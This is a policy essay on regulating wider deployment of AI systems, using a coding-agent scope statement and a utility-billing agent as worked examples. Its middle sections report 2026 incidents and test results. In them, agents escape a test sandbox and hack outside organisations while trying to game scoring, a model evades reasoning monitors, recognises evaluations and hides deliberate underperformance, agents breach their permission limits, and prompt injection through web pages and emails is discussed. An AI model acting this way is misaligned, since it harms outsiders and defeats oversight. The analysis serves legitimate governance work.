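| Internal or public use | Whether outsiders have access | Harm done by or to the developer's own staff | Calling a wide release a test or preview |

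Most of these conditions are easier to measure than purpose or capability because the developer's computers already record them. Without access to those records, outsiders would have to take the developer's word. The conditions also capture changes that don't alter the model itself. CERRE includes new tools, revised instructions, altered filters and weaker human oversight among the changes that can affect a high-risk system's compliance.

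Developers often try out new versions on a random sample of existing users or on selected business customers, and CERRE finds it unclear whether the AI Act treats this as testing or as release. Under the Commission's guidelines, even internal use counts as putting a model on the market if the developer uses the model in processes that are essential to a service it sells or that affect people's rights in the EU.

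The number of possible combinations is a further problem. If each of the six conditions had four possible settings, there would be 4,096 ways to deploy one model. A developer could test only the most permissive setting and assume that stricter ones are safer. That assumption is reasonable for passwords and internet access, but it may be wrong for other conditions. For example, a person who has to approve every small step may stop reading the requests.

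### A scope statement for a coding agent

For example, a developer that sells an AI agent for writing software could combine the approaches by stating the agent's purpose, naming the model whose capabilities it has tested, and limiting the conditions of deployment.

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 5.0, with version 2.3 of the software that runs it as an agent |
| Purpose | Writing, testing and reviewing business software. This excludes software that controls medical, transport or industrial equipment, and tools for breaking into computers |
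| Users | Up to 20,000 programmers at companies whose identity the developer has checked |
| Tools | Reading and changing files in one project, and running tests on an isolated machine without internet access. No passwords to live systems and no personal data |
| Supervision | At most 30 minutes' work before a programmer reviews it. A programmer approves every change before it goes into the product |
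| Safeguards | A filter for requests to write malicious software, a log of every command, and a monitor that stops the agent if it tries to leave the isolated machine. The agent also stops if the monitor fails |
| Place | Customers' projects only. The developer's own use needs a separate statement |

An outside inspector could check every item except the purpose from logs and settings. To check the purpose, the inspector would have to read a sample of the code, and might still not be able to tell that a piece of arithmetic will be used in an insulin pump.

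The next table applies the three approaches, and current law, to five changes.

| Change | Listed use | Capability of the model | Conditions of deployment | Trigger in current law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access and passwords to live systems | Same | Same, if testers examine the model alone | Outside the limit on tools | Probably none |
| 200,000 users | Same | Same | Outside the limit on users | None |
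| A hospital as a customer | Depends on what the hospital builds | Same | Outside only if the agent reaches patient data | Possibly the AI Act or device law |
| Eight-hour runs overnight | Same | Unknown, if earlier tests used short tasks | Outside the limit on supervision | Probably none |
| Model 5.1 | Same | May differ | Outside the named version | Possibly state transparency reports |

The agent still writes business software, but its new tools let it do much more damage. A web page might contain hidden instructions that the agent follows by mistake, and with passwords it could change a live product without a programmer's approval. The tools are also more dangerous together. Reading private files is fairly safe if the agent can't send anything out, and so is reading strangers' web pages if it has no private files, but an agent that can do both and also send messages could leak the files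 to a stranger. If the model poses a systemic risk under the AI Act, its provider must consider such risks in its continuing assessment, but no new decision is necessary. Adding a second monitor along with the tools would not put the agent back within the old limit on tools, because nobody has tested how well the monitor works when the agent has internet access.

**Ten times the users.** Suppose 20,000 programmers each start ten sessions a day, producing 12 million sessions in 60 working days. If none caused serious harm, the rule of three from the driverless-car calculations gives an upper limit of about one harmful session in 4 million. At that limit, 20,000 users would have one harmful session every 20 working days, and 200,000 users would have one every two days. The earlier record is good evidence about the rate because the users and tasks are similar, though the new customers may be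 less experienced. It is weaker evidence about faults that affect many copies at once. Every copy uses the same model, so a change to a popular software library could cause thousands of them to make the same mistake at about the same time.

Knowing that a customer is a hospital does little to show whether its use of the coding agent is within the stated purpose. Using the agent to improve the hospital's staff rota program is probably within it, as long as the project contains no personal data. Writing software that sets drug doses is outside it. The hospital might also use the agent to write a program that sends patients' details to the underlying model and ranks them for emergency treatment. Emergency triage is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so a European hospital that did this would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even though the coding agent would only have written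 the program. A rule banning hospital customers would block the rota work but miss a software firm that builds the triage program for a hospital.

If the agent works overnight for eight hours without a check, a mistake made at a random moment continues for four hours on average before anyone sees it, compared with 15 minutes under the old half-hour limit. During that time, the agent may build more work on the mistake. Thousands of good half-hour sessions provide little evidence about this risk, just as short flights provide little evidence about how an engine will perform after hours at high power. Splitting the overnight run into sixteen half-hour sessions would still break the limit, because no programmer would review the work in between.

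A new model version can behave differently even when its purpose and conditions of use stay the same. If Model 5.1 comes from the same initial training run as 5.0, the Commission treats it as the same model. Under California's law, the developer would have to publish a new report if 5.1 is a "substantially modified" frontier model, and the developer would initially decide whether it is. The version number is not a reliable guide because the developer chooses it, so the scope statement should also include a digital fingerprint of the model's files, which changes whenever the files do. Logs from 5.0 would still be useful evidence of what programmers ask for and how quickly they review the work, but not of how often 5.1 makes a dangerous mistake.

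## Tests that AI developers run before wider use

No authority has to approve a scope statement like the one for the coding agent, so AI developers decide for themselves when a model needs new tests and which results should delay a release. The largest developers publish their frameworks for these decisions. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, applied its framework to a model it considered capable of serious cyberattacks and published much of the evidence.

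### What triggers a new assessment

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. According to The Decoder, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's management decides.

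OpenAI's framework applies to new frontier models and to existing models whose deployment conditions change so much that earlier reports on their capabilities or safeguards no longer fit. OpenAI gives the examples of letting customers fine-tune a model, publishing its weights and adding significant features, but does not list an increase in the number of users.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, relies on Risk Reports that assess the dangers of the company's models and its measures against them. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so it reviews wider use on a schedule rather than before it begins. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a risk assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or much better performance.

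The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which all three companies have signed, comes closest to treating wider use as a reason for reassessment. Providers of models with systemic risk must send the Commission's AI Office a report before release. They must update it when their reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, for instance because the model has new tools or because people use it in materially different ways. The code also calls for providers to set points at which they will run lighter tests, and user access is one possible basis for choosing them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document relating its practices to the code and to California's law.

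| Framework | What triggers a new assessment | Who decides | Does wider use of an unchanged model count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, an unexpected jump in capability, or a significant change in deployment conditions | Management, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Only if the earlier reports no longer apply |
| Anthropic | The regular reporting date, or a much more capable model | Anthropic's leadership, with some outside review | Not as a trigger, but the next report should cover it |
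| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a later version with materially greater capability | An internal governance body | Generally not |
| EU code of practice | A new model, or a change that undermines the case for accepting its risks | The provider, which reports to the AI Office | Yes, if the change in use is material |

Under the code, the provider still chooses the test points and judges whether a change is material, much as a device company decides whether to file a new 510(k).

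### Safeguards as permission, and Anthropic's pause

Under these frameworks, a developer may release a model with a dangerous capability but must meet a higher standard of safeguards. For example, it may sell a model that could help build a weapon if it believes that its filters, monitoring and access limits will prevent that use. By contrast, the Commission disregards safeguards when it considers exempting a model from the systemic-risk rules.

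Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February. Under the new version, the company does not promise to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported at the time. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

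Anthropic argues that if the more careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause that allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

The argument is reasonable for a single company, but it weakens the commitment. Under these policies, a close rival is a reason to carry on, and it is also when developers are most tempted to release a model too early. Aviation avoids this problem because the FAA applies the same ETOPS limits to every airline, so no airline loses passengers to a competitor that is exempt from them.

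### Use inside a company

In July 2026 OpenAI ran many AI agents through a difficult test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Their main aim seemed to be working out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

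These agents harmed outsiders while the developers were still testing them, so a rule that took effect only at public release would have come too late. Medicine and aviation already set separate limits on testing. A drug company has to apply to the FDA before it gives a new drug to people in a trial, and an aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate from the FAA to fly a prototype.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack and early results from Astra, a forthcoming model, as the reasons for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. The company also held back its largest planned training run and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It restarted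 the run on August 28.

OpenAI required its Astra model to pass tests of whether it respects restrictions before staff could use it, and only a limited group could use it at first. Software monitored all its tool use and could alert people with the power to stop it. Despite these controls, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on September 20, as the Press Trust of India reported, and the company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.

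### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, making Astra the company's first model at this level.

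The evidence for the rating came from benchmarks and trials supervised by experts. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a second test from recent flaws, and Astra succeeded on it much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the supervised trials, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks without technical advice from the experts.

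Outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking problems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI was right to choose the stricter rating given the mixed evidence.

The rating did not delay the release for long. On September 3 OpenAI began giving access to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions.

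OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, came out on the same day and covered the whole release. A few days with the first customers could reveal some obvious faults, but OpenAI did not announce any results it needed from them before widening access. The staged release therefore limited early exposure but did not serve as a test the model had to pass before wider use.

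OpenAI's case for release depended on three safeguards:

- **Refusals.** Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Four private firms looked for serious jailbreaks in the full system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, although its own searches found some, which it then tried to block.
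- **Monitoring.** Software reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can stop a task. It runs alongside the work, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes.
- **Limits on access.** Only vetted defenders can use a setting called Daybreak Blue, in which Astra refuses far fewer security tasks.

The third safeguard shows how much scope can change while the model stays the same. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a demonstration attack under the ordinary settings and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI moves a customer to Daybreak Blue, it acts a little like the FAA approving an airline for ETOPS, but OpenAI also makes the model and profits from its use.

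The evidence from monitoring is less reassuring. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI argues that Astra's better behaviour matters more than monitoring. That is plausible, but if monitoring gets weaker as the model improves, it is a poor basis for releasing the next model.

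OpenAI was also still working out what a Critical rating should require. An April 2025 critique of its revised framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond at that level. Sixteen months later, OpenAI was revising the rules, building the safeguards and judging whether they were good enough at about the same time.

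### Later steps

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access, and to what | Evidence OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Daybreak organisations, then paying users and developers, to Astra | Capability tests, attacks on the safeguards, simulated use and tests by outside groups |
| September 29 | Users of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra | New tests of malicious emails, long tasks and changing permissions |
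| November 5 | Selected security customers, to GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model | Flaws found in real software, and tests of whether the model stays within its task |

The launch of dots is the best example of a developer gathering new evidence about an unchanged model. Each dot has its own computer and browser, handles recurring work, and can follow up by email, text message and Slack. In one test of these added abilities, OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails, 16,600 of which contained attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. Human testers then found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information, and OpenAI changed its rules on when dots must ask for confirmation. As before, management made the decision after the Safety Advisory Group gave its recommendation.

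The result for emails is weaker than it looks. If the attacks were independent, no successes in 16,600 would put the success rate below about 1 in 5,500, by the rule of three. But each of the 100 runs contained 166 attacks on one agent, and an agent that resists the first may well resist the rest. If we count runs instead, by the same rule up to 3 per cent of agents could still be vulnerable.

GPT-6 Cyber followed a similar path to Astra. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI first offered it to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attack work such as penetration testing, and planned to extend access to all approved customers over the following weeks. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. This is good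 evidence that the model is useful and powerful, but not that it is safe to release more widely.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) describes two measures that were more relevant to wider access, stricter account security and a simulated test based on the Hugging Face attack. The same article reports that some security researchers complain the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use freely available models with the safety features removed. Delaying access also holds back defensive work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the EU's cybersecurity agency used the company's models to find four flaws in software used by EU institutions, all since fixed.

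In late September Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Such tests can therefore stop a release, at least when the company's managers take the results seriously.

### What kind of evidence these tests provide

Most of this evidence resembles the early ETOPS programme, in which engineers look for faults before passengers fly. A benchmark measures what a model can do on a fixed set of problems. Testers attack the safeguards to see what gets through. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, asking Astra to do the next step in a simulation.

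In that simulation, monitoring software flagged 34 of Astra's actions as serious, such as using a secret password without permission, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's rate was about half as high, but OpenAI cautions that the result reflects use by its own staff better than use by customers, whose tasks differ.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also like a comparison with a predicate device, and it has the same weakness. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI's 5.6 models were involved in that summer's unauthorised hacks. Improving on them is welcome but a low bar, like showing that a new hip implant is safer than one the manufacturer has recalled.

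Controlled trials with people are rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of practical tasks in a real laboratory, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

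About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded. This gap was just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

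The trial shows that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished. A trial of this size would have missed even a doubling of the completion rate about seven times in ten. The trial also shows why benchmarks can mislead, since models at the time already outscored experts on written biology questions.

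The trial's results appeared in February 2026, about six months after it ended, and OpenAI released Astra seven months later. Astra scored 56 per cent on a set of virology questions, where about 31 per cent would put a human expert in the top fifth. The trial does not show how much Astra would help a novice. OpenAI rates it High in biology as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies might change this. A drug company can spend years on a trial because the drug will not change, but an AI developer may replace a model before researchers finish their analysis.

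### Why behaviour in tests may not carry over to use

A model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. If a model broke the rules in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it treated the task as a test, testers would measure a rate of 5 per cent if it recognised half the tests and zero if it recognised all of them. Apollo had three days and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

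A model can also behave worse when it mistakes a real task for a test. The UK institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real targets.

Small differences between tests can also change which model appears safer. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Astra never attacked it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of the runs. In the UK institute's simulation, internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the institute found unrequested attacks in 29.2 per cent of Astra's runs and 6.3 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, The Next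 Web reported on September 28.

People also use AI systems for longer than most tests last. OpenAI gave dots a sequence of related tasks with changing limits on what they were allowed to do. Testers found moderate breaches of those limits in 8.6 per cent of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent when there were ten. People are meant to use dots for weeks of work, and nobody knows whether the rate would keep rising over that time.

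A model may score low on a test of dangerous abilities because it refuses to answer, because the prompts are poor, or because it underperforms deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the cases. This shows that Astra can usually hide deliberate underperformance from that monitor, but not that it underperforms without being told to.

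### Who checks from outside

Several outside groups tested Astra before its release, including the UK institute, Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Their findings were useful partly because some conflicted with OpenAI's. But OpenAI gave them limited time and access, and none could stop the release. Outside review is more firmly established in Anthropic's rules. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

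On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that developers embed evaluators from other organisations. Anthropic committed to do this whether or not others did, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could see a model during training and internal use, when the summer's incidents happened, instead of for a few days before release. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge or whether the evaluators could block a decision. The evaluators will also need a way to report to someone outside the company, which the Boeing engineer who worried about MCAS did not do.

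On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the evidence on Astra before management approved the release, but management would still decide whether the evidence was good enough.

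## A rule for widening the use of AI systems

OpenAI's managers judged whether Astra's safeguards were good enough, and they also decided how widely to release it. A rule that kept those two decisions apart would have three parts:

1. Every deployment of an AI system, including use inside the developer's own company, has a written scope that an approving body has accepted. The scope covers the version, purpose, users, tools, time without supervision and amount of use.
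2. A developer may add a safeguard to lower the risk within that scope, but the scope stays the same.
3. A developer that wants a wider scope applies for it with evidence about the wider use. Until the approving body decides, the system stays within the old scope.

The developer can still cite the safeguard in its application. A filter that blocks instructions hidden in web pages, for example, is a good reason to consider giving an agent internet access. But the developer has to test the filter on an agent that browses the web, and someone else has to judge the result. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from past disasters, draws the same principle from modern safety engineering, that "safety can only be evaluated in the context of use".

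### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose an AI agent handles 1 million tasks a month and causes serious harm ten times. A new safeguard halves the harm per task, so the monthly total falls to five. If the developer then lets the agent handle 5 million tasks a month, the total rises to 25, which is 2.5 times the total before the safeguard. Halving the harm per task offsets only a doubling of use, so the safeguard would have to prevent 80 per cent of the harm to offset a fivefold increase.

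This assumes that the extra tasks are as safe as the old ones. If one in ten of the extra tasks were twenty times as risky, the monthly total would be 63 instead of 25. The added risk would not show up in the safeguard's record on the old tasks.

### Whether people take back safety gains

Safeguards may also make people less careful. The economist Sam Peltzman argued this in 1975 about features that the US government had required in new cars in the 1960s, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and dual braking systems (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). His main conclusion was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). He thought that drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously, so that more deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it. Robertson's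 *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) pointed to other studies that had found substantial reductions in deaths inside cars.

Later studies disagree about how much drivers offset safety regulation by taking more risks, but few support a complete offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits seemed to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with better data and found little or no offsetting.

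Seat-belt laws provide a better test because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence of riskier driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths inside cars. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise in most of the models, but they did in some that gave more weight to populous states.

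Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, come closest to supporting Peltzman. They studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag. Neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they concluded that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips. But airbags don't prevent collisions, and the sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit.

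*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) looked at driving behaviour more directly, using all the speeding tickets that Israeli police issued in 2018. Car models with systems that warn of lane drift, a close car ahead or a pedestrian had about 11 to 14 per cent more tickets. The link appeared only among models whose drivers also got many parking tickets. People who choose cars with these systems may differ in other ways too, so the systems may not have caused the speeding.

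These studies give reasonably good evidence that some people offset part of a safety gain by being less careful, but weak evidence that they offset all of it. None of the studies concerns AI, but a programmer who knows a monitor is watching an agent might plausibly check the agent's work less carefully. If people offset half of the gain in the example above, expanding to 5 million tasks would cause about 38 serious harms a month instead of 25.

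The figure of 25 comes entirely from the developer's decision to allow more use, so the case for the rule doesn't depend on careless users. Levees are a closer comparison than seat belts. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, by Ding, Lin and colleagues, combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use data. After engineers built a levee, development behind it sped up more than development nearby. Each house was safer from ordinary floods, but a rare flood could destroy more houses. The researchers think regulation may gradually have reversed the effect, which is mildly encouraging for a rule that limits exposure. But many things affect where towns grow, and the study shows only an association.

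### Wider use also brings wider benefit

A rule that total harm must never rise would be a bad one, because it would block some expansions that leave people much better off. Suppose each task in the example is worth $1 to users and each serious harm costs $20,000. Before the safeguard, a million tasks bring $1 million in benefits and $200,000 in harm, for a net gain of $800,000. After the expansion, 5 million tasks bring $5 million in benefits and $500,000 in harm. Total harm is 2.5 times as high, but the net gain rises to $4.5 million.

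The approving body should therefore weigh harm against benefit, as the FDA does with a new indication. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that authorities must assess safety and effectiveness together, and that AI policy has paid too little attention to whether the systems work. The benefit of extra use can be smaller than early use suggests, because the people who gain most from a product are often the first to buy it. In the example, the extra 4 million tasks add $400,000 in harm, so the expansion is worthwhile only if those tasks bring an average benefit of more than 10 cents each.

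Adding up dollars also hides who gains and who loses. In Peltzman's study, drivers got faster trips while pedestrians bore the added risk. Similarly, people who never use an AI agent may suffer when one leaks their data. This method also works badly for harms so large that even one would be unacceptable, such as an attack that disables a power grid. For these harms, the chance that any copy of the system causes one matters more than the average net gain per task.

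### What existing proposals say about expansion

Several proposals would require approval for AI systems, and they differ mainly on what the authority should approve. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, recommends a gate before a foundation model (its term for a general-purpose model) goes on the market. Critical or high-risk applications would need to pass another gate. On expansion, it recommends that:

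- existing agencies for each sector approve sets of uses according to their risk;
- developers document planned and foreseeable modifications as part of their first risk assessment;
- authorities compel companies to restrict, suspend or retire a model that causes harm.

None of its 16 recommendations calls for a new approval when the number of users grows. It does suggest lighter requirements for small companies with fewer users, which implies that a company should face heavier ones as it grows.

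AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws lessons from the FDA but does not treat it as a road map. The institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* argues that the FDA approach works best for a particular application, where testers can check whether it is safe and effective. It warns that approving the underlying model may be unworkable.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests before its next step, and the regulator uses the results to allow or forbid that step. This requires a recognisable product, companies the regulator can identify, risks it can measure and tests it can observe. With AI, companies along the supply chain can retrain a model or build it into other software, so it is hard to say when a new product exists. A company that deploys the model may make the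 riskiest decisions but lack the access or expertise to test it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but that regulators could develop them as they learn.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approving frontier models, but it also proposes proceeding in stages. It lists three urgent preparations and four more that governments should seriously pursue before approvals begin.

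The rule proposed here avoids some of these difficulties by requiring approval for a deployment instead of a model. A driverless car company in California already has to update its safety case when it adds an area or type of road, and an AI developer could do the same when it adds a tool or a group of users. But some dangers arise before anyone sells an application, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the scope has to cover internal use.

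The White House Accord of September 2026 does not create a licence. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that it provides for safety audits but leaves companies free to develop as fast as they like. His economic model has three competing laboratories and starts from an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance would fall to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on the share devoted to more capable models would reduce it to 4.1 per cent. These figures rest on illustrative assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show how extra safety work can reduce risk much less than limiting the pace of expansion.

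Gan takes his starting figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, outside assessors estimate each company's risk from its safety case and the government caps that risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is also a judgement rather than a measurement. A cap on a company's total risk would discourage careless expansion, because the risk from extra use would count towards the cap.

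### The design of the rule

Each part of the rule can borrow from a regime that already exists.

| Design choice | Rule for AI | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a decision | A new purpose, type of user or tool, longer unsupervised work, a version outside the agreed plan, or use above a ceiling | California's list of changes for driverless cars, except for the ceiling |
| Who decides | A public body, which approves the system and, for risky uses, the customer's operation as well | The FAA's separate approvals of aircraft and airlines |
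| Evidence for more of the same use | The record so far, plus checks on new groups of users | ETOPS |
| Evidence for a new tool | Attacks on the safeguards, then a supervised trial | Early ETOPS |
| Evidence for a new purpose | A comparison with current practice, on an outcome that matters to people | New drug indications |
| Changes agreed in advance | Updates that pass a set test need no separate decision | FDA change control plans |
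| Steps | Each limit depends on performance at the last one | ETOPS |
| Monitoring | Error counts and causes, which the developer reports to the authority | The world fleet's engine shutdown rate |
| Shrinking | The developer may narrow the scope at once, and the authority may order it to | Drug warnings, and the shorter ETOPS limit for some 787s |

The ceiling on use is the only part of this rule without a clear precedent, since regulators of drugs and aircraft mostly let use grow freely. AI needs a ceiling because a single fault can affect every copy at once, as with the coding agent, and because use can grow tenfold in weeks, before anyone has examined the record. The ceiling should be high for harmless uses, or it will waste people's time.

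If developers alone judged whether a change needs the authority's decision, the rule would repeat a weakness of the 510(k) system. Olympus decided that its sealed duodenoscope needed no clearance, and the FDA did not receive the company's reasons. An AI developer could make the first judgement on small changes but send the authority a short notice of each one, and the authority would have a few days to object.

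The rule also has to bind both the developer and the company that adapts its system. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which a developer builds a general system and a specialist adapts it. In the model, suitable standards for both led to better safety and performance than standards for only one, because each could rely on the other to do its part. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits the experience with ETOPS, where airlines' maintenance mistakes caused several early engine shutdowns.

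Monitoring should take place where people use the system as well as at the developer's offices. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* likewise recommends repeated local checks of health care AI after release.

### One agent, two requests

A hypothetical AI agent answers electricity customers' questions about bills and sets up repayment plans. Its scope covers two suppliers and 200,000 cases a month. A serious error is one that costs a customer at least $500. Human staff make 25 serious errors per 100,000 cases. The agent made 20 per 100,000, or 40 a month. Then the developer added a program that checks each repayment plan, and the agent's rate fell to 10 per 100,000, or 20 a month.

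The developer now asks to serve ten suppliers, handle a million cases a month, and let the agent order disconnections for unpaid bills.

| | Ten suppliers | Disconnections |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly volume | 1 million cases | 10,000 orders |
| Evidence | 120 serious errors in 1.2 million live cases | No errors in 300 past cases |
| Highest plausible error rate | 12 per 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Human staff's error rate | 25 per 100,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
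| Decision | Approved in steps | Refused for now |

The authority approves the ten suppliers even though the agent would make about 100 serious errors a month, 2.5 times as many as before the checking program. On the 800,000 extra cases, staff would make about 200 errors and the agent about 80, so the expansion prevents about 120 errors a month overall.

The approval has conditions because the new suppliers' customers may be different. Staff check the agent's first 20,000 cases at each new supplier, and the agent stops working at that supplier if they find more than five serious errors. At its usual rate, it would make two in that many cases. If its rate at one supplier were five times as high, the check would catch this about 93 per cent of the time. The check would usually miss a doubling of the rate, but the agent would still make fewer errors than staff. The volume rises to 600,000 cases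 for two months, then to a million. The suppliers must also keep enough staff to take over if a single fault stops the agent everywhere, much as a twin-engine aircraft needs an airport within reach.

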